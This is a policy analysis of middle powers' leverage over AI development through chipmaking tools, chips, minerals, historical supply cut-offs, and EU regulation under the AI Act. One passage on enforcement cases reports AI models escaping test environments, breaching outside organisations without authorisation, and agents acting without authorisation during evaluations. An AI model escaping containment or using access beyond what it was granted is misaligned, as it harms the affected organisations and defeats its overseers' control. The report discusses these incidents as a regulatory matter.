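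Then, in October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a separate light source that it says has 90 percent Chinese components. It promised commercial use in three to five years. The output was 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver several hundred. South Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) attributed the announcement partly to politics. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that Beijing wants to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. He added that China had earlier made a claim about a simpler lithography machine, and that he has yet to hear of that machine in mass production. Experts doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade.

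These dates range from 2028 to after 2036, and they partly refer to different milestones. Making a first working chip is much easier than building a machine that a factory can rely on. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first commercial chips made with this type of machine in 2019. China should need less time because it can copy a working design and has hired people who built it. Still, China seems unlikely to have enough of its own machines to matter for AI before the early 2030s.

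American chipmakers would not buy such a machine, so the United States would depend on ASML as much as before. But the Dutch would lose leverage over China, including the power to keep it behind, which Washington values. Older machines already give China a partial way round the restrictions, since SMIC uses them to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times. However, Negele and colleagues report that Huawei produced only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, whereas Chinese firms had imported roughly one million the year before. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but losing servicing would give Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to switch to Chinese machines.

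American replacements are less advanced than the Chinese ones. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, uses X-rays from a particle accelerator to print patterns and hopes to be producing chips in 2028. When it introduced itself in October 2025, it had shown test patterns but no commercial chips. The Commerce Department has proposed up to $150 million in support for another start-up, xLight, to develop a more powerful light source, but that light source is meant to work with ASML's machines. If xLight succeeded, ASML would depend even more on American parts.

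### Processors, memory and packaging

Withholding chips would hurt AI companies almost at once because they install chips about as fast as they arrive. A wafer of advanced processors spends roughly three months in the factory, so if only fabrication stopped, some chips would still be on the way. Suppose existing orders covered the first three months and installed compute would otherwise triple in a year. A one-year halt in fabrication, with no replacement supply, would then leave companies with 56 percent less compute than planned at the end of the year. An export ban on finished chips would bring the shortfall closer to 67 percent, the loss if no new chips arrived all year. Either measure would slow the growth of compute, making it harder to train larger models and serve new customers.

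South Korea's position is weaker than Taiwan's but still strong. SK hynix has about 57 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory. Akimitsu's concentration score of 4,174 implies that Samsung and the American firm Micron have about 21 or 22 percent each, so the two Korean companies together have nearly four fifths of the market.

If South Korea withheld its memory and all of Micron's went to American chips, the United States could replace about 21 percent of new supply. A one-year halt would still leave American developers with 53 percent less compute than planned, assuming compute would otherwise have tripled, and set them back about eight months. Micron is American, but it has made its high-bandwidth memory largely in Japan and Taiwan, so those two governments could block much of its supply.

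Packaging is the last step, and without enough of it, chips already made can't be used. TSMC's first plant in Arizona was making Nvidia processors by late 2025, but they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so making them in Arizona did not protect the United States against a Taiwanese cut-off. Packaging may still be the quickest step to move, because it doesn't need the most advanced lithography and Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico.

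### How soon American plants could take over

The table lists American plants that companies have announced since 2020, with their original target dates. The last column gives the outcome, or the latest target the company had set by January 2026.

| Plant | Announced | First target for production | Outcome or later target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first plant | 2020 | 2024 | Late 2024 |
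| TSMC, Arizona, second plant | 2022 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, Texas | 2021 | Second half of 2024 | 2026 |
| Intel, Ohio | 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Amkor, Arizona (packaging) | 2023 | 2025 or 2026 | Early 2028 |

TSMC's first plant is the only one that met its date, though the company had warned in 2023 of a slip to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers to install the equipment. TSMC's second plant and those of Samsung and Amkor have slipped by roughly one to two years. Intel's has slipped by five years or more because Intel was short of money and customers. A government estimating when its leverage will end could reasonably add one or two years to the date announced by a company with firm orders, and more for a company without them.

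Micron expected the first wafers from a new memory plant in Idaho in 2027 and production in New York around 2030. SK hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana from the second half of 2028, using chips it makes in Korea. The Indiana plant would move the final assembly of that memory to the United States, but Korea could still stop the supply of chips.

TSMC's planned output in Arizona is modest at first, at 20,000 wafers a month for the first plant and 600,000 a year for the first two together. Its larger plan matters more for Taiwan's leverage. In 2025 TSMC raised its intended investment to $165 billion, for six chip plants and two packaging plants, and its chairman said about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona once those plants were complete. The third plant is not due until around the end of the decade, so TSMC is unlikely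 to reach that share before the early 2030s.

Trade terms also give Taiwanese companies a continuing reason to move chip production to the United States, however Taiwan uses its leverage. Under an agreement that Washington and Taipei announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to back another $250 billion in credit. While a company builds a plant there, it may import 2.5 times the planned capacity free of American chip tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company that sold only its plant's full output and these duty-free imports in the United States would make 40 percent of its American sales there.

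Taiwan has limited the shift of chip production to the United States. In 2025 it refused an American proposal to split production evenly, and its policy is to keep TSMC's newest generation of technology in Taiwan, ahead of the company's foreign plants. If the policy holds, the most advanced chips will still come from Taiwan even when Arizona makes a large share of the total.

### What a halt would deny as the American share rises

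The same formula shows how quickly this leverage weakens. The table assumes that a complete one-year halt takes effect immediately, and that the United States could still get a share of new supply equal to the American share of production. The delay is how much later installed compute would reach a given level than it would have without the halt.

| American share of new supply | Compute denied, if it would have tripled | Delay | Compute denied, if it would have grown by half | Delay |
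|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10 months | 30% | 11 months |
| 20% | 53% | 8 months | 27% | 9 months |
| 30% | 47% | 7 months | 23% | 8 months |
| 40% | 40% | 6 months | 20% | 7 months |
| 50% | 33% | 4 months | 17% | 5 months |

Taiwan's leverage falls in proportion as the American share rises, a gentler decline than Clayton and colleagues find for small buyers. While compute is growing fast, a halt could still deny nearly half of next year's compute even if the American share reached TSMC's 30 percent. If compute growth slowed from tripling each year to 1.5 times a year, Taiwan would lose more leverage than if the American share rose from 10 to 50 percent.

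An accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the supply left after a halt depends on the smallest American share among the steps withheld. If American plants made 30 percent of the processors but packaged only 5 percent of them, a Taiwanese halt would leave 5 percent of supply.

Washington could, however, order American plants to put AI first. The most advanced factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers. If AI took a third of all leading-edge wafers and American plants made 10 percent of the total, turning all of them over to AI would meet 30 percent of its needs. Packaging and memory would then hold the United States back, which is a reason to watch the plants that do this work as closely as the famous ones in Arizona.

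### Strong levers that are dangerous to use

These are arguably the most durable levers middle powers have. Every attempt to copy the lithography machines has failed so far, and moving fabrication takes years even with large subsidies and a willing company. Negele and colleagues list the obstacles at length but still consider Europe's position in the chip supply chain an important source of leverage if governments use it strategically.

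The case against using supply positions as leverage is that it could harm the countries that do so. Brookings opposes the tactic, noting that Europe, Japan and South Korea rely on American processors, models and cloud services. It prefers to make the mutual dependence more visible, as a reason for restraint on all sides. Taiwan faces a greater danger than Europe. American weapons and the prospect of American help are its main protection against a Chinese attack, and America's need for Taiwanese chips is part of the reason for that help. Cutting off the supply would put this support at risk. South Korea relies on American troops, and its memory makers earn much of their income from American customers.

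Taiwan has the legal means to restrict chip exports and has tried them on a weaker opponent, South Africa. In September 2025 it announced controls on chip shipments there in a dispute over the location of its representative office, but suspended them within days. Countries that use their leverage over chips may also face retaliation. CSIS reports that after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a maker of simpler chips, Chinese retaliation disrupted supply chains as far away as Honda's factories in Mexico.

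Taiwan has used its position in chipmaking mainly to bargain with Washington over money and market access. It turned down an even split of production and obtained lower tariffs, in exchange for investing in plants that will reduce its leverage. This bargain gives Taiwan no say over how American companies develop AI.

A threat of this kind would probably have to be very large to work, because few people would believe it. Washington would have reason to concede only if the harm from a cut-off, multiplied by the chance of one, exceeded the harm from conceding. If it put the chance that Taiwan would stop shipments at 1 percent, a cut-off would have to do more than a hundred times as much harm as conceding. Equal access to American models might be a small enough demand to meet that test, especially if Taiwan asked for it quietly and as part of a wider trade deal. A pause in AI development would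 almost certainly be too large a demand.

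## Minerals and the record of past supply cut-offs

No government has yet withheld chips or lithography machines from the United States, so nobody knows from experience how long that threat would keep working. But governments have cut off supplies of oil and rare earths, and the dates of those cut-offs help in estimating how long other forms of leverage might last. Minerals also matter directly to AI because chips and data centres contain them. China refines most of these minerals, so mineral leverage is more often used against middle powers than by them.

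### Concentration at the refinery

China is the dominant refiner of gallium, graphite, rare earths and cobalt. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration on which a monopoly scores 10,000, Akimitsu puts gallium production at 9,804, graphite processing at 8,649, rare-earth processing at 8,100 and cobalt refining at 6,241. Gallium goes into power-conversion chips and optical links, and graphite and cobalt go into batteries. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and four of them, used in powerful magnets, account for most of the group's market value. The table gives the index at each stage, with copper for comparison.

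| Mineral | Reserves in the ground | Mining | Refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | No deposits of its own | None | 9,804 | 99% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |

For every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are the least concentrated by country and refining is the most. China refines most of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3 percent of the reserves. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. Plants recover gallium, a trace element in aluminium ore, while refining the ore into alumina. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu concludes that companies and governments created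 this concentration, which means others could build refineries elsewhere.

That conclusion is strongest for gallium and graphite, and harder to apply to rare earths because the reserve figures lump all 17 metals together. Dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, come mostly from clay deposits. China and Myanmar mine about 83 percent of the world's supply of these two, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *Rare Earth Elements*. A country could build a refinery for them and still have too little ore. Reserves grow when prices rise, as uranium buyers found after the Second World War, but a new mine takes years to open.

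### Why the danger is lost supply, and how much AI needs

Gallium in chips and rare earths in cars are cheap inputs, so the risk to buyers is losing supply rather than paying higher prices. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. But a factory that can't get rare-earth magnets can't finish its motors, whatever it is willing to pay. Prices matter more to magnet makers, because rare earths are about 40 percent of their costs.

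AI hardware needs small amounts of critical minerals. The IEA estimates that the 57,000 tonnes of magnets China exported in 2025 would be enough for 6,700 AI data centres, so a hundred new ones would need roughly 850 tonnes. Japan makes at least 3,000 tonnes a year of sintered magnets, the high-performance type, or about 5 percent of the world total. It could supply all hundred data centres if they had priority over other buyers. World output of primary gallium in 2025 was 909 tonnes, about 36 lorry loads.

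Cutting off minerals is a poor way to slow AI in particular, because the country affected would probably run short of cars long before it ran short of servers. The IEA estimates that if China fully enforced the controls it announced in October 2025 and refused every licence, $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk. Cars account for more than $3 trillion of that and data-centre servers for about $350 billion. These figures are upper limits, since they count the whole sale price of each affected product and assume that manufacturers find no way around the controls.

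### What middle powers hold

Australia mines about 7 percent of the world's rare earths. The Australian company Lynas runs one of the two largest refineries outside China, in Malaysia. Smaller separation plants, which split mixed rare earths into individual metals, operate in France, Estonia and Viet Nam. Japanese and South Korean firms make magnets. Brazil and India have large deposits but barely mine them.

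None of this gives middle powers much of a threat against the United States. If Australia and Malaysia withheld rare earths, American buyers could turn to MP Materials, which mines and refines them in the United States, and return to China for the rest. These countries have more to gain by offering a supply that China doesn't control. The offer is most valuable while few other plants exist, and it might help a government get access to American models as part of a wider deal. It has no obvious use for slowing AI development, since it would make American supply more secure.

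Japan's chip materials are a stronger lever, and Japan has used them once. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual export licences for three materials that South Korean chip and display makers bought mostly from Japan. They included photoresists and hydrogen fluoride, a chemical for etching and cleaning chips. The Korean chip plants kept running. Within about a year they had switched to Korean and other suppliers for much of their hydrogen fluoride, but they still relied on Japan for the most advanced photoresists, which were harder to copy and so gave Japan leverage for longer. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new Korean government proposed a settlement of the labour dispute.

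### Rare earths from 2010 to 2026

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the disputed Senkaku Islands. Rare-earth shipments from China to Japan then stopped for nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012). Japan released the captain while the dispute continued. China produced 97 percent of the world's rare earths in 2010 and had cut its export quotas by 40 percent that year. FPRI's *Digging Deeper Rare Earth Metals and the U.S. China Trade War* (2019) argues that China probably had other reasons for the quotas that predated the collision, such as getting foreign processing firms to move to China. Some rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold.

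China's leverage over rare earths did not last. Eugene Gholz, a professor of public affairs, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) that markets corrected the vulnerability quickly and without much help from government policy. He cited new supply and China's difficulty in administering the restrictions. Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust* explains that some Chinese exporters got around the embargo by shipping rare earths mixed with small amounts of other material. Prices peaked in 2011 and had lost most of their gains by 2013. The World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas in 2014, and China dropped them at the start of 2015.

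Gholz was right about the first few years, but the recovery in supply was fragile. Lower prices ruined some of the new producers, including Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine and went bankrupt in 2015. Japan did better by combining state support for Lynas with a programme to use less rare earth, and its demand is now 30 percent below the 2010 level. Japan's dependence on China has nevertheless risen again to around 70 percent, a figure that *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* takes from a Japanese energy institute.

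Meanwhile, China's hold on rare earths shifted toward magnet production. Its share of all rare-earth mining fell to 69 percent by 2025, but its share of sintered magnet production rose from about half in 2005 to 94 percent in 2024, while Japan's fell from nearly half to about 5 percent. Mining shares alone would have given the false impression that China was losing leverage.

China used it again on 4 April 2025, when it required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers outside China cut production or stopped their lines. China then granted more licences, and exports recovered over the following months. That summer, as part of a trade deal that also covered rare earths, Washington lifted a ban on selling chip-design software to China. The concession was small because the ban was only weeks old.

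Many magnet makers had begun using holmium in place of the restricted metals. In October 2025 China added holmium and four other rare earths to its export control list. It also claimed authority over foreign products containing more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths, much like the American foreign direct product rule. A month later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, it suspended the October measures for a year.

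China has since extended that suspension to 10 January 2027 (Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) lists the goods concerned). The April 2025 licensing rules remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. China also banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has suspended this ban until 27 January 2027, though it still applies to military users. Short suspensions maintain the threat of a cut-off without exposing buyers to its full effects.

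### Oil from 1973 to 1986

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel. By January 1974 OPEC, the wider cartel of oil exporters, had raised its price from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. The embargo worked badly because oil companies sent Arab oil to other customers and non-Arab oil to the countries under embargo, which spread the shortage across all importers. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974 without the full Israeli withdrawal they had demanded. They had more success with smaller requests. In November 1973 Japan and the European Community issued statements closer to the Arab position.

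OPEC's power over the price lasted much longer because people could not quickly replace their cars, boilers and power stations. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in consumption for each one percent rise in price. Typical estimates for oil are around 0.05 in the short run and 0.3 in the long run. If the price quadrupled and incomes stayed the same, consumption would fall by about 7 percent at first (4^−0.05 ≈ 0.93) and eventually by about a third.

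The long-run response to high oil prices became visible after the Iranian revolution pushed them above $30 a barrel around 1980. By 1983 the world used about a tenth less oil than in 1979. Utilities had switched to coal, gas and nuclear power, and American cars used less fuel. High prices had also paid for new oil fields in Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea.

OPEC's share of world crude output fell from just over half in 1973 to about 30 percent in 1985. Saudi Arabia had cut its output by well over half to hold up the price, but it abandoned that policy late in 1985, and the price more than halved within months. OPEC has since recovered some of its share, which Akimitsu puts at 32 to 40 percent in recent years. Importing countries gained a lasting defence by founding the IEA in 1974 and agreeing to hold emergency stocks. The IEA reports that its members made their largest release ever in March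 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East, and that the release helped limit the disruption.

### How long the leverage lasted

| Cut-off | Peak | Leverage largely gone | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo on named countries | October 1973 | March 1974 | 5 months |
| OPEC's power over the oil price | 1973–74 | 1985–86 | About 12 years |
| Chinese rare earths, first use | September 2010 | 2012–14 | 2 to 4 years |
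| Japanese hydrogen fluoride for South Korea | July 2019 | About 2020 | About 1 year |
| Chinese rare earths, second use | April 2025 | Still working in December 2026 | 20 months so far |

The end dates are judgements. OPEC's influence over prices, for instance, would look shorter if counted from the second price peak around 1980, about five years before the collapse.

The cases differ most in what happened to prices afterwards. OPEC kept oil expensive for over a decade, which funded its competitors' investment. Rare-earth prices fell within about two years, many of the new competitors failed, and China could use its leverage again. A supplier can apparently use a chokepoint more than once if it lets prices fall between uses. By the same reasoning, a Dutch or Japanese supplier would probably keep its position longer if it used a threat briefly and then sold normally, unless the target government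 had already decided to pay for a replacement.

Oil is also a poor guide to how fast buyers of minerals will adapt. Drivers and power companies reacted to the oil price because they paid it directly. The final buyers of a server or a car barely notice the price of the rare earths inside it, so they have little reason to use less until a shortage stops production. Magnet makers do react to the price, and the US Department of Energy estimates that doubling it would cut the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 percent, but they would still need some. New supply also takes longer, since a shale well can start producing within months, while a new mine usually needs a decade or more from discovery.

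### Which mineral levers will weaken, and when

Stockpiling can be the fastest way to weaken a supplier's leverage over minerals. The IEA estimates that stocks of 11 high-risk materials for all countries other than the dominant supplier would cost less than $900 million a year. In early 2026 the United States announced a $12 billion public-private plan to buy and store critical minerals, according to Industrial Info's *IEA Highlights Strengthening Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026). A one-year stock delays the effect of a cut-off by a year, so a cut-off lasting only a few months would achieve almost nothing. Governments could build such stocks within two or three years if China allowed it, but China is the obvious seller and can refuse export licences to buyers who are hoarding.

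New refineries take longer. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining at over 90 percent in 2023 and 85 percent in 2025, and projects 70 percent by 2035 if planned plants open on time. The formula for price rises that Clayton and colleagues use gives a rough estimate of how this would affect China's leverage. If σ, the ease of switching suppliers, is 6, the 58 percent rise in import prices at a 90 percent share falls to 46 percent at 85 percent and 27 percent at 70 percent. If switching is much harder (σ = 2), prices rise to 10 times their original level at a 90 percent share, 6.7 times at 85 percent and 3.3 times at 70 percent. China would still have substantial leverage in 2035, roughly half as much as in 2023 in the first case and about a third as much in the second. These estimates assume that China's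 share of each buyer's imports equals its share of world refining.

Building a magnet supply outside China will take longer still. The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to reach roughly 60,000 tonnes in 2035. Existing and announced refineries outside China could supply less than 40,000 tonnes, and magnet plants only about 18,000 tonnes, or 30 percent of demand.

Across the minerals the IEA tracks other than rare earths, the leading refiner's average share rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, despite concern about export controls.

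| Input | Who holds the lever | Likely timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | China | Could weaken within a few years if alumina plants add recovery equipment |
| Rare-earth refining | China | Weakening now, still strong in 2035 |
| Rare-earth magnets | China | Beyond 2035 on announced plans |
| Graphite | China | No decline in sight, as China also leads in synthetic graphite |
| Cobalt | Congo for ore, China for refining | Already weaker in car batteries, more than half of which now contain none |
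| Tungsten | China | No date, as substitutes only reduce the amount needed |
| Photoresists | Japan | No date |

Gallium is the most promising case for buyers. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production without new mines. Companies have announced recovery projects in countries including Australia, Canada, Greece and South Korea. The final refining to the highest purity may be the obstacle, since only one or two specialised firms supply the equipment for it.

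A supplier keeps its leverage mainly where replacing it would lose money. Refineries outside the leading country cost 20 percent to over 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run, according to the IEA. The established supplier can also cut its prices until new competitors fail. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived.

But it can be cheap for a government to support production that is unprofitable for a company. The IEA estimates that price support for a typical rare-earth refinery would cost about $18 million a year. In July 2025, the US Defense Department provided similar support on a larger scale by guaranteeing MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. A country whose leverage rests only on lower costs can therefore lose it within a few years of another government deciding to fund production, and can regain it if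 that funding stops, as happened with rare earths after 2010.

Japan's photoresists are harder to replace because competitors must meet purity standards and pass customer tests, which takes more than money, and the market is too small to attract many firms willing to try. They are therefore one of the few materials that give a middle power leverage it could expect to keep into the 2030s. Withholding them from American chipmakers would still expose Japan to retaliation from the United States, the ally that protects it, and Japan depends on China for most of its rare earths.

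## Market access and national regulation

A government can also use access to its market as leverage. Companies that want to sell there have to accept its rules, and the government needs no factory or mine to impose them. The European Union has the largest market of any middle power, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models. Middle powers use this leverage mainly to influence how companies develop AI. It does little to secure access to the models, because a government that shuts a model out of its market denies it to its own people.

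### How the Brussels effect works

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how EU rules spread abroad. When the EU sets a condition for selling in its market, foreign companies comply because the market is too valuable to leave. If making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two, they apply the condition everywhere, including in countries that never passed the rule. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. Other governments may then copy the law, partly because their own exporters already comply with it, which Bradford calls the de jure effect.

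A company facing a new rule in one market makes two decisions. It stays in that market if it earns more there than compliance costs. It follows the rule in other countries only if keeping a separate version for them would cost more than it would save. Apple has made the second decision both ways. The EU required a common charging port on phones from the end of 2024, and Apple adopted it on new iPhones worldwide in 2023. But when the EU made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple allowed them only in the EU, because it can vary software by country at little cost.

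A developer would have to spend heavily to train a separate AI model for Europe, but it can cheaply vary the documents, filters, age checks and data settings around it. Schwab and colleagues set out an argument by Christoph (2026) that this makes the Brussels effect weaker in AI than in privacy. To meet the EU's data-protection law, firms rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep laxer ones elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell everyone the same model while giving European customers full documentation and other customers much less.

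The counter-argument, credited to Iradukunda (2025), is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a signatory that follows them in Europe in practice follows them everywhere. Both arguments can hold, but for different rules. A disclosure rule will probably stay in Europe, while a rule that changes training or safety testing is likely to spread, if the company accepts it at all.

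### What Europe is worth to a developer

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives a rare public measure of foreign sales. About a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). In September 2025, however, Anthropic said that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude models came from abroad (Malay Mail, 2025). Most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses, so user counts greatly overstate what foreign markets are worth to it.

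Google depends more on foreign sales. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about half its 2024 revenue outside the United States, including 29 percent of the total in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most of that foreign revenue came from advertising, which a ban on an AI model would not directly stop.

Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about $50 billion. If the foreign share has stayed at a third and the EU supplies half of it, EU sales would be worth about $8.4 billion a year. A hundred staff to handle compliance paperwork, at a hypothetical $500,000 each, would cost $50 million, only 0.6 percent of those sales.

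The EU's maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, a fine in December 2026 could not exceed $138 million, but one in 2027 could reach about $1.5 billion. Even the larger fine equals about eight days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the Commission demanded a change that would delay a major model by a month, Anthropic might do better to pay the fine. Only the threat of losing the EU market could be enough to enforce a demand that large.

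### The EU's powers since August 2026

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

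These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, through its ordinary interface or source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine companies up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing information or access, or ignoring such a requirement.

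Companies don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in July 2026 that developers must evaluate their own advanced models before placing them on the EU market. She also announced, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, a plan to expand the EU's own testing capacity, which should be ready by 2027.

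A second aim in the remarks was to ensure that Europeans have access to models with strong cyber capabilities. This makes the threat of a ban less credible, because a developer that knows the Commission wants its model in Europe has reason to doubt that the Commission would remove it.

The AI Office is also small. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, it had 140 staff in the months before its powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026. With 40 safety staff, that is little more than one specialist for each company. Bradford counts a regulator's expertise among the conditions for the Brussels effect, and evaluating a frontier model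 takes far more of it than checking a charging port.

### The first enforcement cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the Commission is asking developers whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

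Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later. The Commission said that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

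The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers consider them outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Commission could argue that a company selling models with systemic risk in Europe must manage those risks throughout a model's life, including during testing. Under the Commission's guidelines, that life begins with the model's main training run.

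If the exemption covers these incidents, the EU can set conditions for the models that companies sell but has little say over how they test the next ones. The Commission may also find it hard to argue that an escape proves negligence. Schwab and colleagues note that the British government's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents acting without authorisation across ten of its own evaluation runs.

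An investigation or more requests for documents would, by themselves, burden the companies little. The Commission would demonstrate much more leverage if it forced a developer to change how it contains models, or to delay a release, and kept that order in place despite American objections.

### The case that the lever is fading

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers can no longer regulate AI development from abroad. Leicht counts a market rule as a development rule whenever a company must change how it develops a model to sell it in a market too important to lose. Leicht thinks such rules work best when few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials agree on the details and companies build compliance departments, so the law is hard to remove by the time opponents notice. Leicht sees the EU's data-protection law as the successful case and thinks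 every later attempt meets resistance sooner.

Those quiet conditions have ended because governments now treat AI as too important to leave to technical officials, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that bind American technology companies. Leicht expects developers to enlist the American government against European rules they find too annoying. A change of president would not help much, because Democrats would not want Europeans regulating American AI companies either.

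American technology companies lobbied hard against the EU's General Data Protection Regulation but failed to stop it, even though the law was well known in Brussels and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to it. The main change since then is that the White House has become more willing to retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. That December the US Trade Representative named European firms that might face restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules, including the French AI developer Mistral.

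These threats mostly concerned rules for online platforms, and they did not stop the Commission from enforcing those rules. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. Each fine was below 2 percent of the legal maximum. The short duration of the violations may partly explain why the fines were so low, but nobody outside the Commission knows how much fear of Washington contributed. If the Commission fined Anthropic 2 percent of the 2027 maximum, the company would owe about $30 million, or roughly four hours of revenue.

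Leicht also cites repeated delays to the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to sixteen months, and those for AI built into regulated products by up to a year. But the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Leicht concedes that the Act's general weaknesses apply least to these provisions, and calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective way of implementing them. However, the Commission might not enforce them once they became expensive for a developer.

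Negele and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to European ambitions, also conclude that Europe's main strategic levers give it limited influence. They estimate that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Europeans who lost access to an American model would therefore have a weaker substitute at home, so enforcing a ban would do Europe more harm.

### Scarce compute

Two further mechanisms, both this reference's own reasoning, could weaken the lever. The first is a shortage of compute. Leaving a market normally means losing its revenue, but a developer that is short of chips already has more demand than it can serve, so if it left Europe, it could use the freed capacity for customers elsewhere.

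If the developer can resell a fraction r of the freed capacity at the same price, it loses only (1 − r) of its European revenue by leaving. The table shows this loss based on an estimate of $8.4 billion a year for Anthropic's EU sales.

| Share of freed capacity resold elsewhere | Revenue lost each year by leaving the EU |
|---|---|
| 0% | $8.4 billion |
| 50% | $4.2 billion |
| 80% | $1.7 billion |
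| 95% | $0.4 billion |

At about 82 percent, the loss from leaving is as small as the estimated maximum fine for 2027.

There are signs of such a shortage. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that this compute cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. With fewer customers, the company could have bought less of it. Even so, the table probably understates the loss from leaving, because European customers would move to a rival that stayed, and many would not come back. A developer would find it much easier to leave if its competitors left too.

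The shortage could also end. Anthropic has signed compute and infrastructure commitments of about $895 billion, about half of which falls due before 2031. If supply overtakes demand, the company will have to pay for chips it cannot fully use and will need customers in every large market. A slump in AI spending could therefore restore much of the leverage that market access provides, whereas the chip levers weaken as the United States builds more plants.

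### Models that stay inside the developer

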